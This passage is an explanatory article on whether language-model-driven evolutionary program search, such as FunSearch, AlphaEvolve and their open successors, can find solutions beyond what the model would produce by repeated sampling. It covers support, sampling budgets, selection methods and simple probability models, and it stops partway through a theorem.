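# Whether evolutionary search with language models can find what the model would not produce on its own

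## What the systems do and what it means to exceed the model's distribution

Evolutionary search with large language models finds computer programs that score well on a stated measure. A language model rewrites existing programs, separate software runs and scores each rewrite, and the better programs go back to the model as starting points for further rewrites. Some of the programs are useful in themselves, such as a scheduling rule for a data centre. Others construct something when they run, such as a mathematical object. The best-known systems, Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), have both improved on the best published results for open problems in mathematics. The model might have been able to write the winning programs anyway, with the search only selecting them from many drafts, or the search may have found programs that the model would not have written on its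 own.

Telling the two apart requires an exact account of what a model "would write". A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, it puts a probability on every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol), draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker for the end. The probability of a whole text y, given a prompt x, is the product of these steps:

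p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(end | x, y₁ … yₜ)

*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model this way, but without the prompt. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) adds the caveat that some sets of next-token probabilities "leak" probability to texts that never end. This makes no practical difference for programs under a length limit.

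The language model is the generator. It receives a starting program, which can be trivial, and proposes a changed version, called a candidate. The evaluator, which is code outside the generator, runs the candidate and returns a score. The system then adds the candidate to a population, from which it picks parents for the next request, favouring high scores. Each request to change an existing candidate is a mutation, and the repeated rounds of proposing, scoring and selecting are the loop. Systems organise the population differently (FunSearch divides it into separate "islands"). In most systems the generator is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers set in training, don't change during the search.

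### From genetic programming to AlphaEvolve

The idea of evolving programs predates language models. Alan Turing suggested it in 1950, Richard Forsyth evolved small programs that classified crime-scene evidence in 1981, and John Koza's books, from 1992 on, established the field under the name genetic programming. In this tradition, the algorithm mutates a program by replacing a random part with another random part, and a small change of this kind often completely alters what the program does.

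In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues replaced random mutation with a language model trained on the edits that programmers commit to code repositories. To compare the two, they planted up to five bugs in a small function that returns the sum of four bits modulo two, and counted how often a single mutation fixed them all. With five bugs, random mutation failed in all 100,000 trials, while a language model with only 300 million parameters still produced working repairs. They then used the evolutionary loop to design two-dimensional walking robots in a simulation called Sodarace. Starting from one mediocre hand-written design, it produced hundreds of thousands of working programs in a domain that, they write, the model had never seen in training. They claimed that the model and evolution together reach solutions that neither could come close to alone.

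Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to open problems with FunSearch, presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They used a frozen version of Google's code model Codey and drew on the order of a million samples from it. People wrote the skeleton of the program, and the loop evolved a single short function that decided the outcome. The paper describes pairing language models with evolutionary algorithms as a way to surpass the models' "nominal" capabilities, an early and rather loose form of the claim that the loop exceeds the model's distribution.

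According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch evolved up to 10 or 20 lines of Python using millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands. It used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one to generate many suggestions and a stronger one to provide occasional better ones. Google did not release the code, but open versions soon followed. Asankhaya Sharma's OpenEvolve came out in 2025, and the system described in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) came out in September of that year under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) announced AlphaEvolve's general availability on Google Cloud on 9 July 2026, after a private preview that had begun in December.

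### Four questions in one phrase

In a survey of the field, Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, write that the model's training distribution constrains the search, and that researchers still debate how far it can discover genuinely novel algorithmic ideas. Whether this is right depends on what it means to exceed a distribution. The phrase covers at least four questions:

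1. **Support.** Does the generator give the solution any probability above zero?
2. **Practical reach.** Would independent drafts from the same generator have found it on the same budget?
3. **Novelty.** Was the solution unknown to people and absent from the training data?
4. **Change in the model.** After training on what the search found, does the generator write such solutions unaided?

To see the difference between them, suppose a problem has a solution that the generator, given only the task description, writes once in a billion drafts.

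### Support

If the generator samples from its unmodified distribution, the solution lies inside the support, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains. A language model's final step, the softmax function, turns finite numbers into probabilities greater than zero, so every token is possible at every step, and so is every finite text that the generation rules permit. The support therefore contains the best solution to each open problem, provided it fits the length limit, along with an enormous quantity of nonsense. In this strict sense no search can exceed the distribution. But the same is true of random typing, so this fact doesn't help in judging any particular system.

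Many applications truncate the model's distribution, discarding improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. The number of tokens kept therefore varies with the shape of the distribution at each step. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proved that a probability threshold can exclude every token that has no place in real text, but necessarily excludes some legitimate tokens too.

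Top-p sampling affects a one-in-a-billion program differently depending on whether its low probability is spread over many tokens or comes from one. A program of 300 tokens, each with a probability of about 93 per cent, has a chance of roughly one in a billion. Top-p sampling can still produce it, because each token is the most likely one at its step, and rescaling raises the program's chance. If a program is instead entirely predictable except for one token with a chance of one in a billion, any ordinary threshold removes that token, and the program's probability becomes exactly zero.

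However, truncation applies to one prompt at a time, and the loop keeps changing the prompt. If the prompt comes to include a parent program that makes the bizarre token likely enough, truncation can keep that token. With truncated sampling, the loop can therefore produce programs outside the support of the distribution given the starting prompt, even though the model's weights haven't changed. This makes "the model's own distribution" ambiguous. In a search with a frozen generator, every candidate comes from that generator under some prompt, so the claim that the loop exceeds the distribution has to refer to the distribution given the starting prompt.

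Even a routine 300-token program is very improbable as an exact text, because the generator could have named a variable differently or swapped two lines. The probability of a single text is therefore the wrong quantity to look at, and Wu and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of all correct completions of a problem. The one-in-a-billion figure should likewise be understood as the chance that a draft solves the problem in any wording.

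### Practical reach

Call that chance s. The probability that at least one of n independent drafts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Researchers call this quantity pass@k, with k for the number of drafts, and usually report its average over a set of problems. Drawing many drafts from the same starting prompt and keeping the best is repeated sampling, or best-of-N. For s equal to one in a billion:

| Independent drafts | Chance of at least one success |
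|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.0008% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 693 million | 50% |
| 3 billion | 95% |

Practical reach is what repeated sampling would find within a stated budget. *The Little Scientist* (2026) puts a FunSearch run of two million programs at $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing. At that rate, an even chance of finding the one-in-a-billion solution would cost about $280,000 to $490,000, which a large company could pay if it cared enough about the problem. Newer models write longer drafts. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured 4,100 to 6,000 tokens per independent draft with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, so the same even chance would take about three to four trillion tokens. The largest budgets in that comparison were between 28 and 48 million tokens, so the solution is far outside the practical reach of any experiment of that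 kind.

A search should therefore be compared with many independent attempts by the same model, rather than with a single draft. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave one model 250 attempts at each issue in a benchmark of real software repairs. The share of issues solved by at least one attempt rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. The model had no memory of its earlier attempts, and none were selected to guide later ones. A loop that makes thousands of requests may beat the model's first draft solely because it makes so many.

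The meaning of "the same budget" is less obvious. Researchers have mostly counted candidates, but a mutation prompt carries the parent program and often several others, while an independent draft needs only the task description. Oved and colleagues found that one candidate from the loop used on average 5.7 times as many tokens as one independent draft, so a comparison at equal numbers of candidates gives repeated sampling less than a fifth of the loop's compute. The starting prompt also matters. In Oved and colleagues' baseline, the generator writes from the task description alone. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) instead uses a baseline in which the generator makes independent edits to a given initial program. If that program is already good, repeated sampling starts with an advantage, and the practical reach is larger.

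A failed baseline also gives only an upper bound on s. If 8,000 independent drafts contain no success, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that s is below roughly one in 2,700. It could still be one in ten thousand, in which case a few times more compute would produce a success, or one in a billion, in which case it would not. If the loop finds something that repeated sampling missed, that result alone is therefore evidence about practical reach only at the budget tested.

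The loop has a chance of finding the one-in-a-billion solution on a modest budget if there is a path to it through scored intermediate versions, each reasonably likely given the one before. Its practical reach depends on whether such paths exist in the problems people care about and how often a search finds them.

### Novelty

How unlikely a model is to write a program is separate from whether the program is new to the world. A program that the model would write once in a billion drafts might use a method from an old textbook that the task description doesn't prompt the model to use. A search that recovers it has found something the model wouldn't produce in practice, but nothing new to the world. Conversely, a program that appears in one draft out of ten may be new to mathematics because nobody had posed the problem before.

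Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that results better than the best known ones are a clear sign of discovery, since the model cannot have retrieved them from its training data if nobody had found them. That is a good argument for novelty, though "best known" means known to the people who checked. It does not settle whether the results were beyond the model's practical reach, because a record score from a million samples that went through the loop does not show what a million independent drafts would have produced.

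### Change in the model

Searching with a frozen generator does not change the generator. If the search finds a program that the model would write once in a billion drafts, the model will still write it at that rate when given the original prompt again, because the program is saved only outside the model. Only training can make the solution part of the model's ordinary output, either after the search or during it (test-time training, which updates the weights on the problem being searched).

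Most evidence on how training changes what a model can produce comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model drafts answers to problems with checkable solutions, and training makes the drafts that pass more probable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. It reports that all the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the original models. Wu and colleagues found mostly the same pattern. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the share of correct first answers from 12 to 96 per cent, but both the original and trained models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. Across the study's benchmarks, one trained model of 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions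 that the original never solved within the sampling budget, but failed to solve 175 that the original had solved.

### Why self-improvement depends on the answers

Self-improvement here means that a model's output becomes training data for its next version. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 drafts for each of many problems, keeps those that pass the check and trains the model on them. A problem with a success rate of one in a hundred almost certainly yields a correct draft, and training can teach the model to solve it at the first attempt. The one-in-a-billion problem has only a one-in-a-million chance of yielding a correct draft. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, a problem without a correct draft gives training no success to reinforce. First-draft performance rises towards what the model previously achieved with 1,000 drafts,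 then tends to stall.

Training can raise the ceiling, because what a model learns from easier problems can carry over to harder ones. The 48 newly solved questions may be instances of this. But training can also lower the ceiling. Wu and colleagues report that training on a leg-counting task raised first-attempt accuracy from 4 to 28 per cent, but after 1,024 attempts the trained model had solved 30 per cent of the questions, compared with 40 per cent for the original. Beck and colleagues state more generally that an update can raise the average quality of the drafts while making a rare, exceptionally good one less likely. A developer who repeats the cycle may then have less to select from each time.

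Suppose that the loop does reach the one-in-a-billion program through intermediate versions. The training data then include a program that 1,000 drafts per problem would almost never have produced. If training on it and its predecessors raises the model's chance of writing it to one in a thousand, the next search can match the old record in about 1,000 drafts on average and use its remaining compute to look for better programs. What the original model could produce in practice no longer limits the search, although a poor evaluator or a problem without intermediate steps still can.

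This argument holds only if two things are true. The search must beat repeated sampling with the same amount of compute, since otherwise it is only a more elaborate way to sample. Training on what the search finds must also make the generator better at new problems, not just teach it to memorise those finds. An early result on the second condition was encouraging. Lehman and colleagues trained a model on the evolved Sodarace programs, which came from a search that started with one hand-written design. The model consistently designed working robots and, with reinforcement learning added, fitted them to the terrain it was given.

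## How one round of the search works

A frozen generator carries nothing over from one request to the next. The search can beat repeated sampling only through what the system around the generator keeps, which is mainly a database of earlier candidates and their scores. Write Dₜ for the database after t requests and x(Dₜ) for the prompt that the system builds from it. The next candidate is then a draw from

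yₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | x(Dₜ))

and it enters the database together with its score. As in repeated sampling, p is fixed, but here x changes. A round therefore comes down to how the system picks earlier programs, what it puts in the prompt, what it asks the generator to write, and how it scores and stores the result.

### FunSearch

The best-known task that Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave FunSearch is the cap set problem. It concerns vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these vectors in which no three add up to zero modulo 3, and the aim is to find the largest one. When n is 8, there are 6,561 vectors and far too many combinations to try them all.

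People wrote a skeleton for this task, a fixed program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that doesn't break the rule. The generator writes only the function that assigns the priorities. At the start, this function gives every vector the same priority. Because the skeleton skips vectors that would break the rule, a bad priority function leads to a small cap set but never an invalid one.

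A round begins with the choice of parents. FunSearch divides its population into islands, which are separate groups of programs that all start from the same initial program and evolve independently. The system picks an island at random and then picks two programs from it. Within the island, it first groups the programs into clusters that have identical scores on every test input, and chooses cluster i with probability

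Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T), where T = T₀ · (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here sᵢ is the cluster's score, n is the number of programs on the island (not the dimension), and T₀ and N are constants. The temperature T sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. If one cluster produces cap sets of 500 vectors and another produces cap sets of 490, the system picks the better cluster 2.7 times as often at T = 10 and about 22,000 times as often at T = 1. T falls towards zero as the island fills up, which strengthens the preference for high scores, then jumps back to T₀ whenever the number of programs reaches a multiple of N.

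Clustering also preserves variety, because a thousand programs with the same scores are together no more likely to be selected than a single program with those scores. Within the chosen cluster, the system favours shorter programs.

Next, the system builds the prompt. It names the weaker of the two programs `priority_v0` and the stronger one `priority_v1`, then adds the header of an empty function, `priority_v2`, below them. The generator, a code model, continues the file. The prompt leaves out the scores, so the version numbers are the only hint that the next function should be better than the last. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two programs in the prompt worked better than one, and that more than two added little.

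The generator usually writes several versions of the whole function for each prompt. Evaluators then run each version inside the skeleton under time and memory limits. They discard programs that crash, run too long or return something invalid. For each remaining program, they combine the scores on the different inputs into one number, such as the mean. These programs go back to the island their parents came from. A typical run used 15 samplers, which query the model, and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors.

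Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of these islands with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. An island can get stuck when no small change to any of its programs improves the score, so the reset moves its compute to a more promising program. Even with these resets, only 4 of 140 runs found the record cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions.

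Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the generator makes little use of the problem's context. They regard it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. On their account, most of the suggestions that help are marginal improvements, which the loop accumulates.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve follows the same cycle but gives the generator more context and lets it change more code. The user marks sections of existing code with special comments, and the search can change anything between the markers. The sections can be in different parts of a file, so a single mutation can change, say, both a neural network's architecture and how it is trained. The user also supplies an evaluation function, which returns one or more scores.

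In each round, the system draws a parent from the database, along with several other programs that serve as inspiration. The prompt shows these programs with their scores, followed by the parent with its own scores and the instructions. Novikov and colleagues list several things that users can add:

- background material, such as equations, code or whole research papers
- alternative wordings, from which the system picks at random to make the prompts more varied
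- the results of running a program, in addition to its score
- instructions that the language model itself wrote, which evolve in a separate database alongside the programs

For longer programs, the generator writes a diff, a list of replacements that each quote a passage of the current program exactly and give the new text for it. Ordinary code then makes the replacements. If the program is very short or a complete rewrite makes more sense, the system can have the generator write the full code instead. In one example, the generator writes that an image classifier's network is too small, replaces three of its building blocks with six, and swaps the training algorithm for a related one.

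An unusual line of code is more likely to survive when the generator writes diffs than when it rewrites the whole program. Suppose an earlier mutation introduced one very unusual line into a program of several hundred lines. A generator that rewrites the program has to reproduce this line every time, and may drop it or replace it with something more common. With a diff, the line stays as it is unless the diff changes it, so the generator has to produce it only once.

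Each new program, from either of the two Gemini models, goes through evaluation in stages. A small test first catches faulty programs, and the rest move on to harder tests only if they do well enough on the easier ones. Most of the computing therefore goes to promising programs, which makes long evaluations practical. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. A language model can also grade properties that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. The researchers also report that scoring programs on several measures often improves the result on the one measure that matters. They suggest this may be because programs that do well on different measures have different structures, and showing them to the generator together leads to more varied proposals.

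Novikov and colleagues describe the database only in outline, as inspired by a combination of islands and MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features other than their score and keeps the best program of each kind. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain version. The evaluator computes features of each program, such as its complexity, and the system divides the range of each feature into equal bins. The bins form a grid, and each program belongs in one cell. The system stores a new program if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there.

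For example, if the features are program length and running time, each divided into ten bins, the grid has 100 cells. A short, fast program with a mediocre score stays in the grid even when a long, slow program scores much better, because the two belong to different cells. If changes to the long program stop producing improvements, the search can still use the short one as a parent. MAP-Elites preserves variety by comparing only programs that are similar in the chosen features, while islands do so by keeping populations apart, whatever the programs look like.

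Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Over successive rounds, it evolved a program that searches for multiplication schemes, rather than writing one directly. After 15 mutations, the program differed from its starting version in the optimiser, the initial values, the loss function (which measures how far a scheme is from being correct) and the ranges of its settings. The search reached this program through scored intermediate versions, but the example doesn't rule out that the same model could have written an equally good program in one long draft.

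### Packing 26 circles into a square

One task that several of these systems have in common is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each circle has a centre (x, y) and a radius r, so a solution consists of 78 numbers. Checking it takes only school geometry. Circle i lies inside the square if

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ

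and circles i and j don't overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii:

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ

The evaluator checks 104 conditions of the first kind and 325 of the second, one for each pair of circles, and then adds up the radii.

An obvious packing is a grid of five rows of five circles, each with a radius of 0.1. They span the square, and their radii sum to 2.5. The last circle fits into a gap between four others with a radius of about 0.041, which brings the total to 2.541. The best published value before AlphaEvolve was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.635. The good packings are irregular, with circles of many sizes, and no simple formula describes them.

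A generator could try to write down the 78 numbers directly. Peran and colleagues describe a method of this kind called OPRO, in which a language model reads earlier solutions with their scores and proposes better ones. With GPT-4 and PaLM 2, its performance fell off beyond about 20 variables. Newer models may well manage more, but language models still have trouble producing exact numbers. Suppose the generator already has the right arrangement and the order in which to list the circles, and gets each digit right with a probability of 90 per cent. Giving all 78 numbers to three decimal places requires 234 correct digits, which has a probability of about one in 50 billion. This requirement is a little too strict, since slightly different numbers can also form a good packing. Even so, a small error will make circles that should touch overlap, which makes the packing invalid.

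The program that *ShinkaEvolve* reports for this task works differently. It places the circles along a spiral, with some in the corners and along the edges. It then improves the positions and radii with SLSQP, a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse arrangement because it may lead to a better one. When progress stalls, it moves single circles or rotates whole rings of them and tries again. Over the 150 generations of the search, the score rose quickly at first, as the programs began to optimise the radii. Constrained optimisation then brought smaller gains, and restarting the optimiser brought the last ones.

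SLSQP, simulated annealing, spiral layouts and restarts are all textbook techniques that appear many times in a code model's training data, though the combination may be unusual. The program does not contain the 78 numbers, which exist only after a computer has run it.

### Search mode

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) call this way of using AlphaEvolve "search mode" in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. They used it by default when they wanted a good mathematical object and didn't mind how hard the program that produced it was to interpret.

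Ordinary local search improves an object through small changes. To find a triangle-free graph with as many edges as possible, for example, a computer can start with a random graph, add or remove one edge at a time, and keep the changes that help. Each step takes almost no computation. FunSearch instead searches among programs that construct graphs. A request to a language model takes vastly more computation than adding an edge, but many attractive objects have short descriptions in code, so the search may need to examine thousands or millions of times fewer candidates. When scoring is very fast, however, the traditional method's speed is hard to beat.

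In search mode, the generator writes a program that itself searches for objects, and the evaluator runs this program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. The program's score is the score of the best object it finds. A single slow request to the model can thus produce a program that examines millions of objects with little compute. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction works better for highly symmetric objects, because the programs that construct them are short, and that search programs work better for objects without symmetry.

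To see what this does to the idea of exceeding the model's distribution, one has to separate programs from objects. The generator defines a probability p(y | x) for every program y. The generator and the computer together define a probability for every object o:

q(o | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all programs y that produce o when run

A program that makes random choices counts here as a separate program for each random seed, with its probability divided among the seeds. The two probabilities can differ enormously. Suppose one in ten of the generator's drafts is a routine program that runs a standard optimiser from many starting points and reliably finds a certain packing. Then q for this packing is at least one in ten, while the chance that the generator would write the packing's 78 numbers directly might be one in 50 billion.

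Some objects are too long for a generator to write out directly. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for a set of whole numbers with few distinct sums but many distinct differences. In search mode, AlphaEvolve first found a good set of 2,003 numbers and later a better one of 54,265. Writing out even the smallest 54,265 whole numbers takes about 260,000 digits. A generator that got each digit right with a probability of 99.99 per cent would have about a one in 200 billion chance of writing them all without a mistake. If a generator's length limit is shorter than the list, the written-out set lies outside its support even in the strict sense.

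FunSearch had already done something similar without search mode. One of its programs generates a collection of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each, which mathematicians can use to build large cap sets in higher dimensions. The evolved code is only a few lines long and ranks the vectors by a rule that people can read and learn from, whereas a search program may produce an object with no visible rule.

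In one sense, it is easy to exceed the model's distribution, because a program the model writes can compute an object far beyond anything the model could write out directly. This takes only a single draft and a computer to run it, not evolution, just as a person who can't multiply two 20-digit numbers mentally can write a program that does. It is harder to establish whether independent drafts from the same generator would have included an equally good program. A fair comparison therefore has to run those drafts on the same evaluator for the same length of time. If the baseline has to write the object directly while the loop may compute it, the result mostly measures the value of the computer.

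In search mode, each new program receives the best object found so far and tries to improve it, so Georgiev and colleagues call these programs "improvers". Early in a run, programs that search broadly tend to do well. Later, the search favours programs that make fine adjustments to an already good object. The final object often comes from a chain of different programs, none of which would have found it alone.

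The system now keeps the object as well as the programs, and the object can improve even if the programs don't. Suppose a generator writes the same mediocre search program 1,000 times. If each copy runs for 100 seconds and continues from where the previous one stopped, the object gets almost 28 hours of continuous search. Independent drafts that each start from a random object get only 100 seconds. The loop would do better even though its programs had not evolved. The change from broad to fine search suggests that the programs in real runs do evolve, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better programs and how much from the longer computation. Measuring this would require letting the independent drafts pass on their best object too.

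### What the later systems change

Peng and colleagues describe OpenEvolve as using a MAP-Elites archive and several islands that regularly exchange good programs. In each round, it samples a parent and several reference programs from one island and asks the model for a modified version of the parent in a single request. OpenEvolve adds little to AlphaEvolve's algorithm, but it is a common baseline because researchers can run and change it.

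*ShinkaEvolve* changes three steps, mainly to save evaluations. One is the choice of parents. The system can weight each program by

wᵢ = σ(λ · (Fᵢ − F_median)) · 1 / (1 + Nᵢ)

where Fᵢ is the program's score, F_median is the median score on the island, and Nᵢ is the number of offspring that the program already has. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the score counts. A program with exactly the median score and no offspring has a weight of 0.5. The best program on the island has a weight of at most 0.1 once it has nine offspring. The system is then about five times as likely to try the average program that it hasn't explored.

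The next change is novelty rejection, which filters out near-copies before the evaluator runs them. A separate model converts each new program's code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar programs get similar numbers. If the embedding's similarity to that of any program on the same island exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program differs meaningfully.

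This filter changes the mix of programs that reach the evaluator. If nine out of ten mutations are near-copies and the filter removes them all, the remaining kind becomes ten times as common among the evaluated programs, but the generator still had to write all ten. Novelty rejection therefore saves a lot of computation when each evaluation is computationally heavy, but it saves no tokens. A count of evaluations alone, such as the 150 in the circle task, can understate how much computation a search used.

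The last of the three is the choice of model. *ShinkaEvolve* can draw on models from several companies and learns during the run which of them to ask more often. It treats this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines: a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between trying out machines and using the one that has paid best so far. After each mutation, the model that wrote it earns the reward

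exp(max(r − b, 0)) − 1

where r is the new program's score and b is the score of its parent or of the initial program, whichever is higher. A failed mutation earns nothing but costs nothing either, and large improvements count disproportionately: an improvement of 1 earns about 16 times as much as an improvement of 0.1. The rule thus favours a model that often fails but sometimes makes a big advance over one that makes steady small gains. The system also asks a language model from time to time to summarise what has worked, and adds its recommendations to later prompts.

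In AgenticEvolve, Peng and colleagues depart further from the original design by putting a language model agent in charge of each island. In the systems described so far, the generator normally writes each candidate in one go and learns how it performs only from the evaluator, if at all. The AgenticEvolve agent keeps a continuous conversation throughout the run, and it can read and edit the current program, write a second program to test it, run the test and look at the output. The official evaluation takes place only when the agent decides to submit the program. When the conversation becomes too long, the agent writes a summary that includes failed approaches and its current plan, and continues from that.

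In one task, items of different sizes arrive one by one, and the program has to pack them into as few bins as possible. The agent has no access to the item sequences that the evaluator uses, but it has information about how they are generated. It can make up similar sequences, find where the program wastes space, and test a repair before submitting it. The system still has islands and MAP-Elites grids, and neighbouring islands still exchange good programs. But the agent chooses which earlier program to continue from, whereas FunSearch chooses parents by a formula.

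With such an agent, it is less clear what counts as a single draft. A candidate from FunSearch is one sample from the generator under one prompt. A candidate from AgenticEvolve may come from many samples with real test results in between, so the generator has already done a small search before the evaluator scores anything. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, each run submitted 90 candidates from three islands, and the agents could run up to ten tests before each submission. A run could therefore include up to 900 tests that a count of official evaluations leaves out. The baseline for such a system should be many independent agents that have the same tools and total budget but never see each other's programs, rather than repeated sampling from a model without these tools.

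## Why keeping the best candidates can reach further than repeated sampling

Once the search has a population, the model samples candidates from p(child | parent) instead of p(candidate | task). A program that is almost impossible as a first draft can be fairly likely as an edit of a program that already contains most of it. But the model can also make a promising program worse, so new parents alone don't guarantee progress. Selection decides which programs become parents, and therefore which distributions the next candidates come from. The argument is that this search can find programs that would take too many samples to find from the task prompt alone, not that it can find programs that have zero probability under that prompt.

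### A solution in five parts

Suppose a solution needs five parts, and a fresh draft contains each one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A draft contains all five with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so repeated sampling needs 100,000 drafts on average.

Now suppose the loop adds the five parts in a fixed order, and every additional part raises the score. An edit keeps the parts already in place and adds the next one with a probability of 0.1. Each part then takes ten edits on average, and the whole solution takes 50. Repeated sampling has to produce all five parts in the same draft, whereas the loop can find them one at a time because it keeps the parts it has already found. If the parts can arrive in any order and one edit can add several, the average falls to about 22 edits, so the loop's speed doesn't depend on the fixed order.

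Real edits also break things. Let r be the probability that a part already in place survives an edit. With j parts in place, an edit makes progress only if all j survive and the next one appears, which has a probability of 0.1 · rʲ. If the edit breaks something, the system goes back to the same parent and tries again. The expected number of edits is

10 + 10/r + 10/r² + 10/r³ + 10/r⁴

| Chance r that a part survives an edit | Expected number of edits |
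|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 310 |
| 0.1 | 111,110 |

At r = 0.5, the first part takes 10 edits and the last takes 160, because the later edits have more to lose. At r = 0.1, an edit is no more likely to keep a part than a fresh draft is to contain it, so the parent is useless and the loop has lost its advantage. (The total comes out above 100,000 only because the formula ignores edits that add several parts at once.)

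Small losses matter more in longer programs. For a solution with 50 parts, the same formula gives about 650 edits at r = 0.99 but about 17,000 at r = 0.9. Repeated sampling would need 10⁵⁰ drafts.

These figures count requests. If each edit uses 5.7 times as many tokens as a draft, the ratio per request that Oved and colleagues measured, 50 edits use as many tokens as 285 drafts. With five parts, the loop then breaks even with repeated sampling at r ≈ 0.16. An advantage this large can remain even when edits use many more tokens than drafts, but not when they routinely destroy existing work.

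The advantage also depends on credit for incomplete solutions. Suppose the evaluator returns 1 for a complete solution and 0 for everything else. Suppose each edit rewrites some parts without regard to which are right, and each rewritten part has a 0.1 probability of being right. The system can't distinguish a program with four correct parts from one with none, so it picks parents blindly. After any number of edits, each part still has a 0.1 probability of being right, and the chance that all five are right is 1 in 100,000. A generator that replaced only the wrong parts could reach a complete solution without any scores, but it would have to identify those parts itself.

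*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys what methods can achieve when they learn about a problem only by scoring candidates. The extreme case is Needle, a problem with no partial credit, where one candidate is the solution and all others score zero. No method can beat trying the candidates in random order without repeats, which finds the solution after about half of them on average.

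### Changing one block or all of them

Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, compare rewriting a whole program at once with rewriting one block at a time. Their program has k blocks, each right or wrong, and its score is the number of right ones. A global mutation rewrites every block, and each comes out right with a probability of one half. Nothing of the parent survives, so keeping the best candidate doesn't help, and the search takes 2ᵏ requests on average. A local mutation rewrites a single block, and the search moves on to the next block once this one is right, which takes about 2k requests in total. With 20 blocks, the global search takes about a million requests and the local search about 40.

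The requests also take different amounts of compute. Meyerson and Qiu assume that the compute needed to write each token is proportional to the length of the text the model has to read. Rewriting all k blocks therefore takes about k² times as much compute as rewriting one. In total, the ratio between the two methods' compute grows as 2ᵏ · k, so for 20 blocks the local search needs about one ten-millionth as much.

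Meyerson and Qiu describe their analysis as "intentionally loose". It assumes that ordinary code can identify where each block begins and ends, and that the generator can improve a block without reading the others. If the generator has to read the whole program but writes only one block, the same accounting gives a factor of about 500,000 for 20 blocks. This is closer to how AlphaEvolve's diffs work, though a real diff can still break code elsewhere that depends on the lines it changes. They also acknowledge that local changes won't be enough for every evaluation function.

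### How fast the best score can grow

In the five-part example, the probability of progress is an assumption. Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, ask more generally what the best possible search can achieve with a given set of operations. Their model has three kinds:

- generation, which produces a candidate from scratch
- mutation, which changes one existing candidate
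- recombination, which combines two or more existing candidates

Each operation uses part of a budget n. A policy uses the feedback so far to choose the next operation and which earlier candidates to apply it to. A policy's performance is the expected score of the best candidate it can find within the budget. Repeated sampling is the policy that uses only generation.

In the simplest version, a candidate is just a number, and the number is its score. With Z standing for fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the operations are:

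- generation: Z
- mutation of x: μx + σ_M · Z
- recombination of x and y: λ₁x + λ₂y + σ_R · Z

If μ is below 1, a mutation on average pulls a good candidate back towards the mean of the fresh drafts. At μ = 1 it leaves the score unchanged on average, and above 1 it improves it. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ do the same for recombination, and σ_M and σ_R set how widely the results scatter. Theorem 1 of the paper combines these numbers into one constant:

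α = min { 1, (1 − μ)/σ_M, (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)/σ_R }

The sign of α determines how the best achievable score grows with the budget:

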